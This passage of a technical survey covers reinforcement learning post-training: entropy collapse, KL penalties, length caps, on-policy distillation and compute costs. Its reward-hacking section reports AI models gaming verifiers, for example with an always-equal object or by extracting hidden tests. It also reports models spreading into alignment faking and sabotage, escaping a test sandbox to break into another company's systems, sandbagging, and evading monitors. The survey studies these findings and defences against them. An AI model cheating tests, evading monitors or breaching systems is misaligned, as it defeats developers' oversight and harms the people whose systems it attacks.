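An even split between two tokens gives an entropy of 0.69, while a 99–1 split gives 0.06. Entropy usually falls during RLVR as the policy settles on approaches that work. It collapses when it falls so fast that the policy writes nearly the same response every time. The policy then rarely produces new approaches, and the responses in each group increasingly succeed or fail together, so the training signal disappears too.

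PPO's clipping contributes to the collapse in entropy. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the gradient that would raise it further. For a token at 0.9, the cap would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the upper limit never affects it. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) adopted the same change and also found that it preserved entropy. However, Khatri and colleagues found that raising the upper limit increased the expected final pass rate only up to a point, then reduced it.

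Other causes, according to work reviewed in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), include the number of updates made from each batch and a lack of variety in the training problems. Heavy SFT makes the problem worse. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compared models after 1.0 and 5.8 epochs of SFT. On its measure, the model with less SFT had 4.3 times as much entropy as the other after 10 reinforcement learning steps and 12.3 times as much after 400. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that eight epochs of SFT produced a worse starting point for reinforcement learning than two.

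Making sampling more random only delays entropy collapse, according to *STARE* (2026). Newer remedies change the training updates. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, found that updates that reduce entropy consistently outweigh those that increase it, and rescaled the two to restore the balance. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prevent any one solution strategy from dominating training. Their largest reported gain over other methods was 13.4 percentage points, on Qwen models.

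High entropy alone doesn't mean a run is going well. Khatri and colleagues' runs with 768 and 2,048 rollouts per update had nearly identical entropy throughout, but the larger batch produced much better results on other tests. A developer should check entropy alongside held-out accuracy and the share of groups with no signal.

### Keeping or dropping the KL penalty

DAPO drops the KL penalty because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Dropping it also removes the need to run a reference model. Khatri and colleagues trained without one for up to 100,000 GPU-hours and saw no instability.

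A penalty can still help stabilise training, especially if the developer wants to preserve other behaviour. DeepSeek used a small coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates, so the penalty limited recent changes more than total change. The penalty also continues to act when a group provides no signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 problems that it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The penalty dominated the updates and mostly held the policy in place.

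The method of estimating the divergence also matters. DeepSeek averages *r* − 1 − log *r*, where *r* is a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. This estimate has little noise when the two models are close, but a token 100 times as likely under the reference model adds 94 to the sum, so a few rare tokens can dominate it. Cursor therefore averages −log *r*, to which the same token contributes −4.6.

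### Length limits

Longer responses often accompany better reasoning, as in R1-Zero, but length can also grow without any gain in accuracy. Plain GRPO encourages this because it averages the loss over each response before combining responses, so each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less. With an advantage of −0.58, each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer receives ten times the penalty of each token in a 10,000-token one. DAPO instead gives every token in the group the same weight, which added only one point on AIME but made training more stable. Composer 2 also leaves out GRPO's division by length.

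Developers cap response length to save compute, but a cut-off response usually has no final answer and so counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was good. DAPO makes the penalty gradual, starting at 16,384 tokens and reaching its maximum at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5 from its reward. Khatri and colleagues instead interrupt long reasoning with a phrase that prompts the model to answer, and found that a length penalty worked no better. In small tests, Cursor saw no benefit from ignoring cut-off responses, although doing so had raised DAPO's score by six points.

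The share of rollouts that reach the cap is one of the most useful numbers in the log. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with 768 rollouts per update, training usually became unstable when this share reached 10–15%, and performance did not recover without intervention. In runs with their final recipe on the same model, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

The best limit on response length also depends on how much compute the developer has. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 after 8,200 updates, accuracy and response length jumped. Khatri and colleagues found that raising the limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but raised the expected final pass rate from 61% to 64.5%. A short run may therefore do better with the lower limit, while a long run can make use of the higher one.

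## Reward hacking and the behaviour that heavy reinforcement learning leaves

RLVR rewards any rollout that passes the verifier, whether or not the policy did the task. If the verifier has a gap, the policy can earn reward in a way the developer did not intend. This is called reward hacking. Sycophancy under RLHF and the tricks that fool AI judges are also reward hacking, but in RLVR the policy exploits a program instead of a person's or a model's judgement. OpenAI says reward hacking is present in all current frontier language models.

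### How a verifier comes to reward cheating

In the date-sorting example, the test program checks that each list the function returns equals the correct one. Python lets a programmer define an object that counts as equal to anything. A function that returns this object passes every test without sorting anything, and training makes the model more likely to write such functions.

A hack can spread even if it is rare at first. Suppose a task is too hard for the policy, and one of eight rollouts returns the fake object while the other seven fail honestly. Under GRPO, the cheating rollout has an advantage of +2.65 and each honest failure has −0.38. A group of only honest failures gives no signal, so the policy learns nothing from an unsolvable task until a rollout cheats and is reinforced. In a run as long as R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million rollouts, a hack that appears once in 10,000 attempts would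 turn up about 530 times even if training never made it more likely.

Better tests close only the gaps a developer knows about. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, but that some still get through as tasks grow more complex and models more capable. Penalizing every shortcut would not work either, because developers often want a model to find them. A verifier that checks only the output can't distinguish calling an existing library to read the dates, which is good programming, from returning the fake object, which is cheating.

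### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found that learning to cheat on coding tests can affect much more than a model's code. The researchers taught a pretrained model about several hacks, such as returning an object that equals anything it is compared with, either by training it on documents that described the hacks or by describing them in the prompt. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones where the hacks worked.

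The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of misalignment, which is behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends. No one had trained it to behave in the ways these tests revealed. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about hiding its real aims behind an acceptable answer. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. It also cooperated with malicious characters in test scenarios.

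After RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, where it used tools. Using more varied prompts in the safety training worked better, and so did preventing the model from hacking, for example by penalising hacks that a classifier detected.

The most surprising remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts, but misalignment on the other tests fell by 75–90%. Anthropic has adopted a milder version for training Claude.

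The researchers measured these rates in a model they had told about the hacks and then trained where the hacks would work. The rates are good evidence that cheating can spread into other behaviour under realistic training, but they are not estimates of how often a released model would sabotage anything.

### Cheating in frontier models

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

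The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Scoring of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The usual rule may also understate what Sol can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Anyone comparing models by benchmark score therefore needs to know how the tester detected and scored cheating. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

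A month later, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was that the models were trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

OpenAI then searched its training records for earlier signs. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing setup, copied the original into its submission and received a high reward. The agent had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was allowed. Complex cheating of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the incident. OpenAI thinks the rewards may have encouraged similar behaviour in the evaluation,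 but it bases this on a review of old rollouts, not an experiment.

Tasks that looked impossible made the problem worse. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI's remedy is to grade how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds, and to reward it for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Training can then reinforce honest behaviour, and not only cheating, on a task with no solution.

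In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the models were less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. A developer who tests only the finished product could therefore miss behaviour that training has left in the model.

### Does reinforcement learning select a character or reshape it?

Researchers disagree about why training on one kind of task changes behaviour on others. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, published in February 2026, a model learns to simulate many human-like characters in pretraining in order to predict text written by and about people. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it.

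This would explain why cheating spreads to other behaviour. A programmer who cheats on tests is more likely to be dishonest in other ways, so rewarding the cheating also strengthens traits that tend to accompany it. *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, christophera's summary of the theory, applies this reasoning to Anthropic's finding that a model trained to cheat on code also showed a desire for world domination.

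The best evidence for the theory is the effect of changing the training prompt. ypyl (2026), in *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior*, notes that fine-tuning on harmful code makes a model malicious in other contexts, but not when the training prompts explicitly ask for harmful code. Inoculation prompting has a similar effect in reinforcement learning. In both cases the model still learns to write the bad code, but writing it on request implies much less about the author's character than cheating does. A simpler explanation, though, is that the model may learn to misbehave only when the prompt permits it, and the later test prompts don't.

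The opposing view is that reinforcement learning will reshape the character as it takes a larger share of compute. A reader's reply to *The persona selection model* cites *AI 2027*, a scenario in which agent training increasingly shapes a model's goals once it uses more compute than pretraining. The original post leaves open how far models will stay persona-like as reinforcement learning grows, and whether a model could pursue goals that don't belong to the Assistant character.

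The Hugging Face incident gives this view some support. Unauthorised probing and the more serious forms of communication between agents both increased during reinforcement learning. Many agents also kept trying to break in after they had found the correct answer, because they believed the grader would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra effort gained them nothing. This preoccupation with graders seems more likely to come from many graded rollouts than from characters in books and web pages. But some agents called the activity unethical and refused to join in, so training had not removed the restraint the Assistant is supposed to have.

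The share of compute spent on reinforcement learning won't settle the dispute. Reinforcement learning supplies so little information per token that it could use more than half the compute and still provide far less information in total than pretraining. But all of that information is about how to act, so it may influence behaviour more than its quantity suggests. Repeating the inoculation experiment at several points in a much longer run would be a better test. If the prompt gradually stopped preventing misalignment from spreading, that would suggest the persona theory becomes less useful as reinforcement learning grows.

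### What to check after a large run

A developer can estimate the hack rate by giving the policy tasks with a known flaw and tasks with no legitimate solution. Any pass on the unsolvable tasks is a hack. For ordinary coding tasks, the developer can run a second set of tests kept out of training. If many solutions pass the training tests but fail the new ones, the policy has either learned to exploit the training tests or found solutions that work only on them. Reading a sample of the passing rollouts helps distinguish the two.

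The measured rate covers only the hacks the developer detects. OpenAI found some of the cheating in its training runs only after the incident, when it knew what to look for and had improved its monitors, which are AI systems that check a model's reasoning and actions.

Behaviour tests need to include long tasks with tools, since Anthropic's misaligned model passed the chat tests. Even a broad set of tests can miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures.

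OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A lower count of misbehaviour may mean that the model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better. METR found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. A developer should therefore also check whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, which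 recommend tracking this and setting thresholds that block further progress.

### Whether the reasoning still reveals cheating

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It differs from readability, because a fluent chain of thought can omit a plan to cheat. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was hard to read but might still have revealed such a plan.

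OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease", with lower monitorability at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces a passage which says that Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested Astra both under normal conditions and with encouragement to evade the monitors. When encouraged, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed.

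OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, but the drop in monitorability weakens that finding because OpenAI relies partly on Astra's reasoning to detect violations.

Reinforcement learning may not be the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that passes information through the same layers several times before producing a token. This lets a model do more computation without writing it out as text. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. The published results don't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training.

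Developers control whether the reward depends on the chain of thought. If it does, the policy can learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader but no longer reflects what the policy is doing. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that automated graders not see the reasoning during reinforcement learning. But OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training of its recent models. Redwood Research reviewed the post and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

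Monitoring also adds to the compute reinforcement learning needs, because other models must read the rollouts. OpenAI reduces this work by checking in layers. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a first layer that looks for patterns in the trained model's internal activity, followed by models that review its reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can then read the full record. By late October 2026, OpenAI was applying this system to all its frontier reinforcement learning runs.

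### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed using them earlier, during training, and requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes AI systems harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants.

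Under the proposal, several senior managers would review the documentation, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that the managers responsible for a run would be held accountable for its safety in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if no one acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Developers would also track where they had used a model's outputs, so that if the model turned out to be misaligned, they could find the SFT examples it had written and the rollouts it had graded for other models.

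By 18 November, OpenAI had put part of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. OpenAI was also holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model met its safety standards.

A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in approving it, so outside checks matter. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors that month. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine training data and successive versions of models to assess OpenAI's claim that training did not give the models an incentive to undermine their developers. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the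 employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

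## Ordering the stages and costing them

Developers usually run several of the four methods in sequence, and each stage supplies the starting model, the training data or the reward for the next. Lambert says these sequences changed more in the past year than in the three years before.

### From three stages to many specialists

InstructGPT's three stages could hardly have come in another order. A developer learns little from comparing two responses that both ignore the question, so SFT came first. The reward model was then trained on comparisons of the SFT model's responses, and PPO required the finished reward model.

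By 2024, the developers of models such as Llama 3 and Tülu 3 had added more stages to this outline, including RLVR. Tülu 3 went through SFT, preference tuning and then RLVR, so its training on checkable tasks started from a model that already behaved well in general. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 with SFT, followed by several stages of reinforcement learning. WalkingLabs' *A Full View of Industrial Post-Training Practice* (2026) explains that after one round of SFT, a model may be able to answer a question but not in the way people prefer.

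In 2025, long reinforcement learning runs became the main part of post-training. DeepSeek-R1's training alternated them with SFT. Alibaba first trained QwQ-32B on maths and code, using an answer checker and code tests. It then trained the model on general tasks for a small number of updates, using a reward model and some rules. According to WalkingLabs, Qwen3 had four stages: SFT on long chains of thought, RLVR on only 3,995 problems, SFT that taught it to answer with or without long reasoning, and reinforcement learning on general tasks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a shorter sequence of SFT, followed by reinforcement learning in many environments at once and then RLHF.

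All of these 2025 recipes train on checkable tasks before general behaviour. This order makes sense because long training against a reward model risks over-optimisation. The long run uses verifiers instead, and the short stage that relies on a reward model comes last, so no later training can undo its effects.

One model still had to learn every subject, and improving one skill made others worse. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, calls this the "see-saw" effect. After a general SFT stage, Xiaomi therefore trained separate specialists in areas such as search, coding, maths and safety, each with its own rewards. It then combined their skills in a single model through multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD).

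DeepSeek made a similar change. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the company kept most of its previous sequence but replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with on-policy distillation. The teachers were more than ten specialist models, each with its own SFT and GRPO training.

NVIDIA kept a mixed stage and added specialists after it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that adding environments left each subject with only a few samples per batch, which diluted its training signal. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialists and distilled them into one student, then trained new specialists from that student and distilled again. Lambert says OpenAI's latest GPT models also use this kind of recipe.

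Developers still use the older methods to train the specialists. NVIDIA trained its software specialist using hidden tests, its chat specialist with RLHF and its search specialist with SFT alone. The arrangement also suits large organisations. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOPD* that teams can train specialists in parallel, and that a failed run affects only one of them.

### How on-policy distillation works

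In ordinary distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the rollout and the teacher scores every token of it. The teacher generates nothing. It reads the student's text and computes the probability it would have given to each token. The training program then gives each token its own advantage:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

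Here π_T is the teacher and π_θ is the student. Suppose the student is writing the date-sorting function and generates a token that starts to sort the entries as plain text. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the advantage is log(0.02/0.6), or −3.4. If the teacher gives another token 0.9 where the student gave it 0.6, the advantage is +0.41. The advantage is zero when both give a token the same probability.

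This advantage, averaged over the student's rollouts, is the negative of KL(π_θ‖π_T). Researchers call this divergence the reverse KL because it is averaged over the student's text instead of the teacher's. It is the same quantity as the KL penalty in RLHF, with the teacher in place of the reference model. *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines, October 2025) notes that a developer whose code already has a KL penalty can implement the method by changing one line.

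The method avoids SFT's exposure bias because the student learns from its own text, and it still gives a signal on every token. In one example, a small Qwen3 model treated a question about how many whole ice cubes remained in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it.

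Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns a high probability. This protects the student from errors in a reward, but the student can still copy the teacher's errors. If a specialist teacher learned to cheat on coding tests during its own reinforcement learning, it will give cheating tokens a high probability, and the student will learn to cheat too.

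Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's prediction to use. The formula above uses only the token the student chose. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this makes the updates noisy and often destabilises training, so DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, however, reports that matching the teacher's wider distribution did not help and consistently gave worse results on some agent tasks. NVIDIA suspects that the teacher's full distribution is unreliable on text unlike the teacher's own. Neither company published a comparison showing which of the many differences between their systems matters.

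### Cost and scores against reinforcement learning

The most cited comparison comes from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on a teacher model's responses and continued its training in two ways. The report compares the resulting models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
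|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's responses | 55.0% | 90.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning did not raise pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, so it made the model more reliable without expanding the set of problems it could solve. Distillation raised pass@64 by only one of the test's 30 problems.

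Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 updates of on-policy distillation raised that to 70%. The company did not train a model to 70% with SFT alone, but extrapolated from a trend to estimate that doing so would take about two million prompts. On that estimate, on-policy distillation used between a ninth and a thirtieth of the FLOP.

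Both experiments began with a capable teacher. They show that copying a skill takes much less compute than discovering it by trial and error, but they don't show that a developer at the frontier, who has no better model to copy, can avoid the discovery. The specialist recipe still uses reinforcement learning to produce the skills, then uses distillation to move them into one model.

### How well the skills transfer

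Ma and colleagues tested several ways of combining specialists on the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained one specialist each in maths, instruction following and software engineering. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the SFT model's performance and 1 is the specialist's, averaged over the three subjects.

| Way of combining the skills | Score | Lowest result in one subject |
|---|---|---|
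| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Reinforcement learning on all subjects together | 0.88 | Similar in all three |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 0.86 | 0.73 in maths |
| SFT on the specialists' rollouts | 0.82 | 0.65 in software |
| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 0.78 | 0.57 in maths |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 0.33 | Poor in general |

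Maths scores fell while the model trained on software, which supports the worry about training on one subject after another. Distillation's lead over mixed reinforcement learning is less secure. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, the two methods were 1.6 points apart, or eight problems, and mixed training did slightly better on one of the two maths tests. Several of the researchers also work at Xiaomi, which uses distillation. The methods differed more clearly in speed. Distillation approached the specialist's level in software after about 30,000 samples, while mixed training needed at least 150,000. The distillation figure excludes the samples used to train the specialists.

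Transfer works best when the student can already produce the behaviour some of the time. NVIDIA found that specialists whose SFT data differed greatly from the student's made poor teachers, because the student's rollouts were unlike their training data. It therefore briefly fine-tuned the student on the specialists' data first. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* compares the results on GDPval (office work), BrowseComp (difficult web searches) and HLE (expert-level exam questions).

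| Test | Student before | After distillation alone | After SFT and distillation | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| HLE | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

On HLE, the student closed only a sixth of the gap, even with the extra SFT. The specialist for that test had trained on 40 billion more tokens of reasoning data, most of them from another company's model, so its advantage probably came partly from solutions the student almost never wrote. The teacher could rarely reward those solutions because it scores only what appears in the student's rollouts.

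Xiaomi claims that distillation preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain, but in its own table the student scores 6.3 points below the teacher on BrowseComp. The score for creative writing, where the student was its own teacher, fell by 3.9 points. More distillation would not necessarily help, since *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some test scores peak within a few updates and then decline. A developer therefore has to test often and choose when to stop.

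### Counting the FLOP

The rule that gave the compute for distilled SFT data works for all of these stages. To generate or score a token, a model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also computes how each parameter affected the loss, which takes about 4 more. A model with *N* parameters therefore needs about 2*N* FLOP per generated or scored token and 6*N* per trained token.

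*N* includes only active parameters, the ones the model uses for a given token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token, so using the total would overestimate the compute by a factor of 33. The rule also leaves out the compute needed to relate each token to earlier ones, which is small for short texts but grows with length.

An illustrative model has 30 billion active parameters and is pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. It is close in size to MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model from Microsoft AI (2026) with 35 billion active parameters.

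| Stage | Tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 6*N* | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| SFT | 4 billion | 6*N* | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.03% |
| RLHF with PPO | 0.5 billion | 18*N* | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.01% |
| AI judge | 3 billion | 2*N* | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | Under 0.01% |
| RLVR, 20,000 tokens per rollout | 328 billion | 8*N* | 7.9 × 10²² | 2.9% |
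| RLVR, 100,000 tokens per rollout | 1.6 trillion | 8*N* | 3.9 × 10²³ | 15% |

The RLHF row covers 500,000 responses of 1,000 tokens, with four models of equal size. The policy generates each token (2*N*), the reward model and the reference model process it (2*N* each), and the policy and the critic train on it (6*N* each), which adds up to 18*N* per token. If PPO made four passes over each batch instead of one, the total would rise to 54*N*, but the stage would still take only 0.03% of pretraining compute.

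The judge in the table is the same size as the policy. Three billion tokens would give it 6,000 for each of the 500,000 responses, enough to read the response and a rubric and write out some reasoning. The judge's compute is in addition to the compute for generating the responses and training on them.

The RLVR run makes 2,000 updates, each from 512 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, or 16.4 million rollouts in total. NVIDIA used batches of this size for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. The run has no critic, reward model or reference model, so each token takes 2*N* FLOPs to generate and 6*N* to train on, less than half the compute per token of PPO with four models. RLVR still takes most of the total compute because it uses so many more tokens than the other stages.

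Rollout length is the first number to check in any such estimate, because it multiplies everything else. NVIDIA limited responses to 48,000 tokens and later 64,000 in its general RLVR stage, but allowed up to 192,000 for its software specialist. An average of 100,000 tokens would be high for maths problems but plausible for long agent tasks.

Matching the compute of pretraining would take about 11 trillion rollout tokens. With 100,000-token rollouts and the same batches, that means about 13,700 updates. This is only about a third more than the 10,400 DeepSeek made when it trained R1-Zero, but each update here uses 16 times as many rollouts.

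### Why chip-hours tell a different story

Two stages with the same FLOP count can take different amounts of chip time, because chips perform far fewer operations per second when they generate text than when they train. A chip can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together during training, but during generation it must read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token.

In a lecture for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, estimates the time for one generation step from two limits, arithmetic and memory. In the notation used here, the step takes at least

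$$\max\left(\frac{2BN}{F},\ \frac{W + B L c}{M}\right)$$

*B* is the number of responses the chips generate at once, *F* is the chips' speed in FLOP per second, and *M* is the number of bytes they can read from memory per second. *W* is the total size of the parameters in bytes. *L* is the length of each response so far, and *c* is the number of bytes the model stores for each earlier token.

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and reads 4 × 10¹² bytes per second takes 7.5 milliseconds to read the parameters of a model with 30 billion parameters of one byte each. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.06 milliseconds, so a chip generating a single response would spend less than 1% of its time on arithmetic. Generating many responses at once lets them share each read of the parameters, and at about 125 responses the arithmetic would take as long as the reading. A model that leaves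 many parameters inactive for each token needs a larger batch, because different tokens use different experts and the chips have to read the parameters of all the experts in use.

Large batches don't solve the problem for long rollouts, because the chip must also read each response's own stored tokens. At 50,000 bytes per token, a response of 100,000 tokens takes up 5 gigabytes. For each new token, reading that data takes 1.25 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds. At that length, the chip can spend at most about 5% of its time on arithmetic, however many responses it handles at once.

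If the chips reach 40% of their top speed in training and 4% in generation, the RLVR run with 20,000-token rollouts takes 9.5% as many chip-hours as pretraining, compared with 2.9% of the FLOP. Generation accounts for a quarter of the run's FLOP but 77% of its chip-hours, which is close to the share of chips Khatri and colleagues assigned to it (64 of 80). With 100,000-token rollouts, the run would take 47% as many chip-hours as pretraining under the same assumptions, and the true figure would be higher because generation slows as responses grow.

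Uneven rollout lengths waste more time. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that generation was usually the slower half of training and that a few very long rollouts took up most of the generation time. NVIDIA sped up generation by a factor of 1.46 by adding a small network that guesses several tokens ahead for the main model to check together. This can increase the FLOP, because the model discards wrong guesses, but it reduces chip-hours.

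Agents also wait for tools. While a test suite runs, the policy does no computation for that rollout, but the rollout's stored tokens may still occupy memory. The tools require their own machines, which the model's FLOP count doesn't include. DeepSeek's system manages hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once. In NVIDIA's reinforcement learning runs, tool and environment faults caused 36% of the software failures, and faults in text generation caused another 56%.

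*DeepSeek-V4* explains that restarting interrupted rollouts from scratch would teach the model to write shorter responses, because short ones are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek instead saves every token as the model generates it and resumes from the last one saved.

Lambert cites an OpenAI estimate that safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute for the generation it covers. In the RLVR example, that would add 0.4*N* FLOP per token, increasing the total by 5%.

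FLOP counts can also overstate how much GPU time a stage takes. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores finished text, which chips do efficiently. Thinking Machines found a ninefold reduction in FLOP compared with SFT, but estimated a reduction of about eighteenfold in GPU-hours. Ma and colleagues ran the teachers while the student was generating text and measured almost no extra time.

### Whose compute counts in distillation

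Suppose the illustrative model finishes with 200 updates of on-policy distillation, each from 1,024 rollouts of 20,000 tokens. Generation, training and scoring by a teacher of the same size together take 10*N* per token, so the stage needs 0.05% of pretraining compute. If the teachers are ten specialists, each trained with its own RLVR run of the kind in the table, counting their training raises the figure to about 29%.

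Stage names can also mislead. DeepSeek moved reinforcement learning into the training of its specialists and used distillation for the final model, replacing its predecessor's mixed reinforcement learning stage. Someone who looked only at the last stage might wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had cut back on reinforcement learning.

Compute is harder to attribute when the teacher model belongs to another company. About 33 billion of the 40 billion tokens for NVIDIA's reasoning specialist were science and maths solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Generating that many tokens takes about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, not counting rejected attempts. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 3,000 times as much. NVIDIA did none of that pretraining, and DeepSeek would have done it whether or not NVIDIA used the model.

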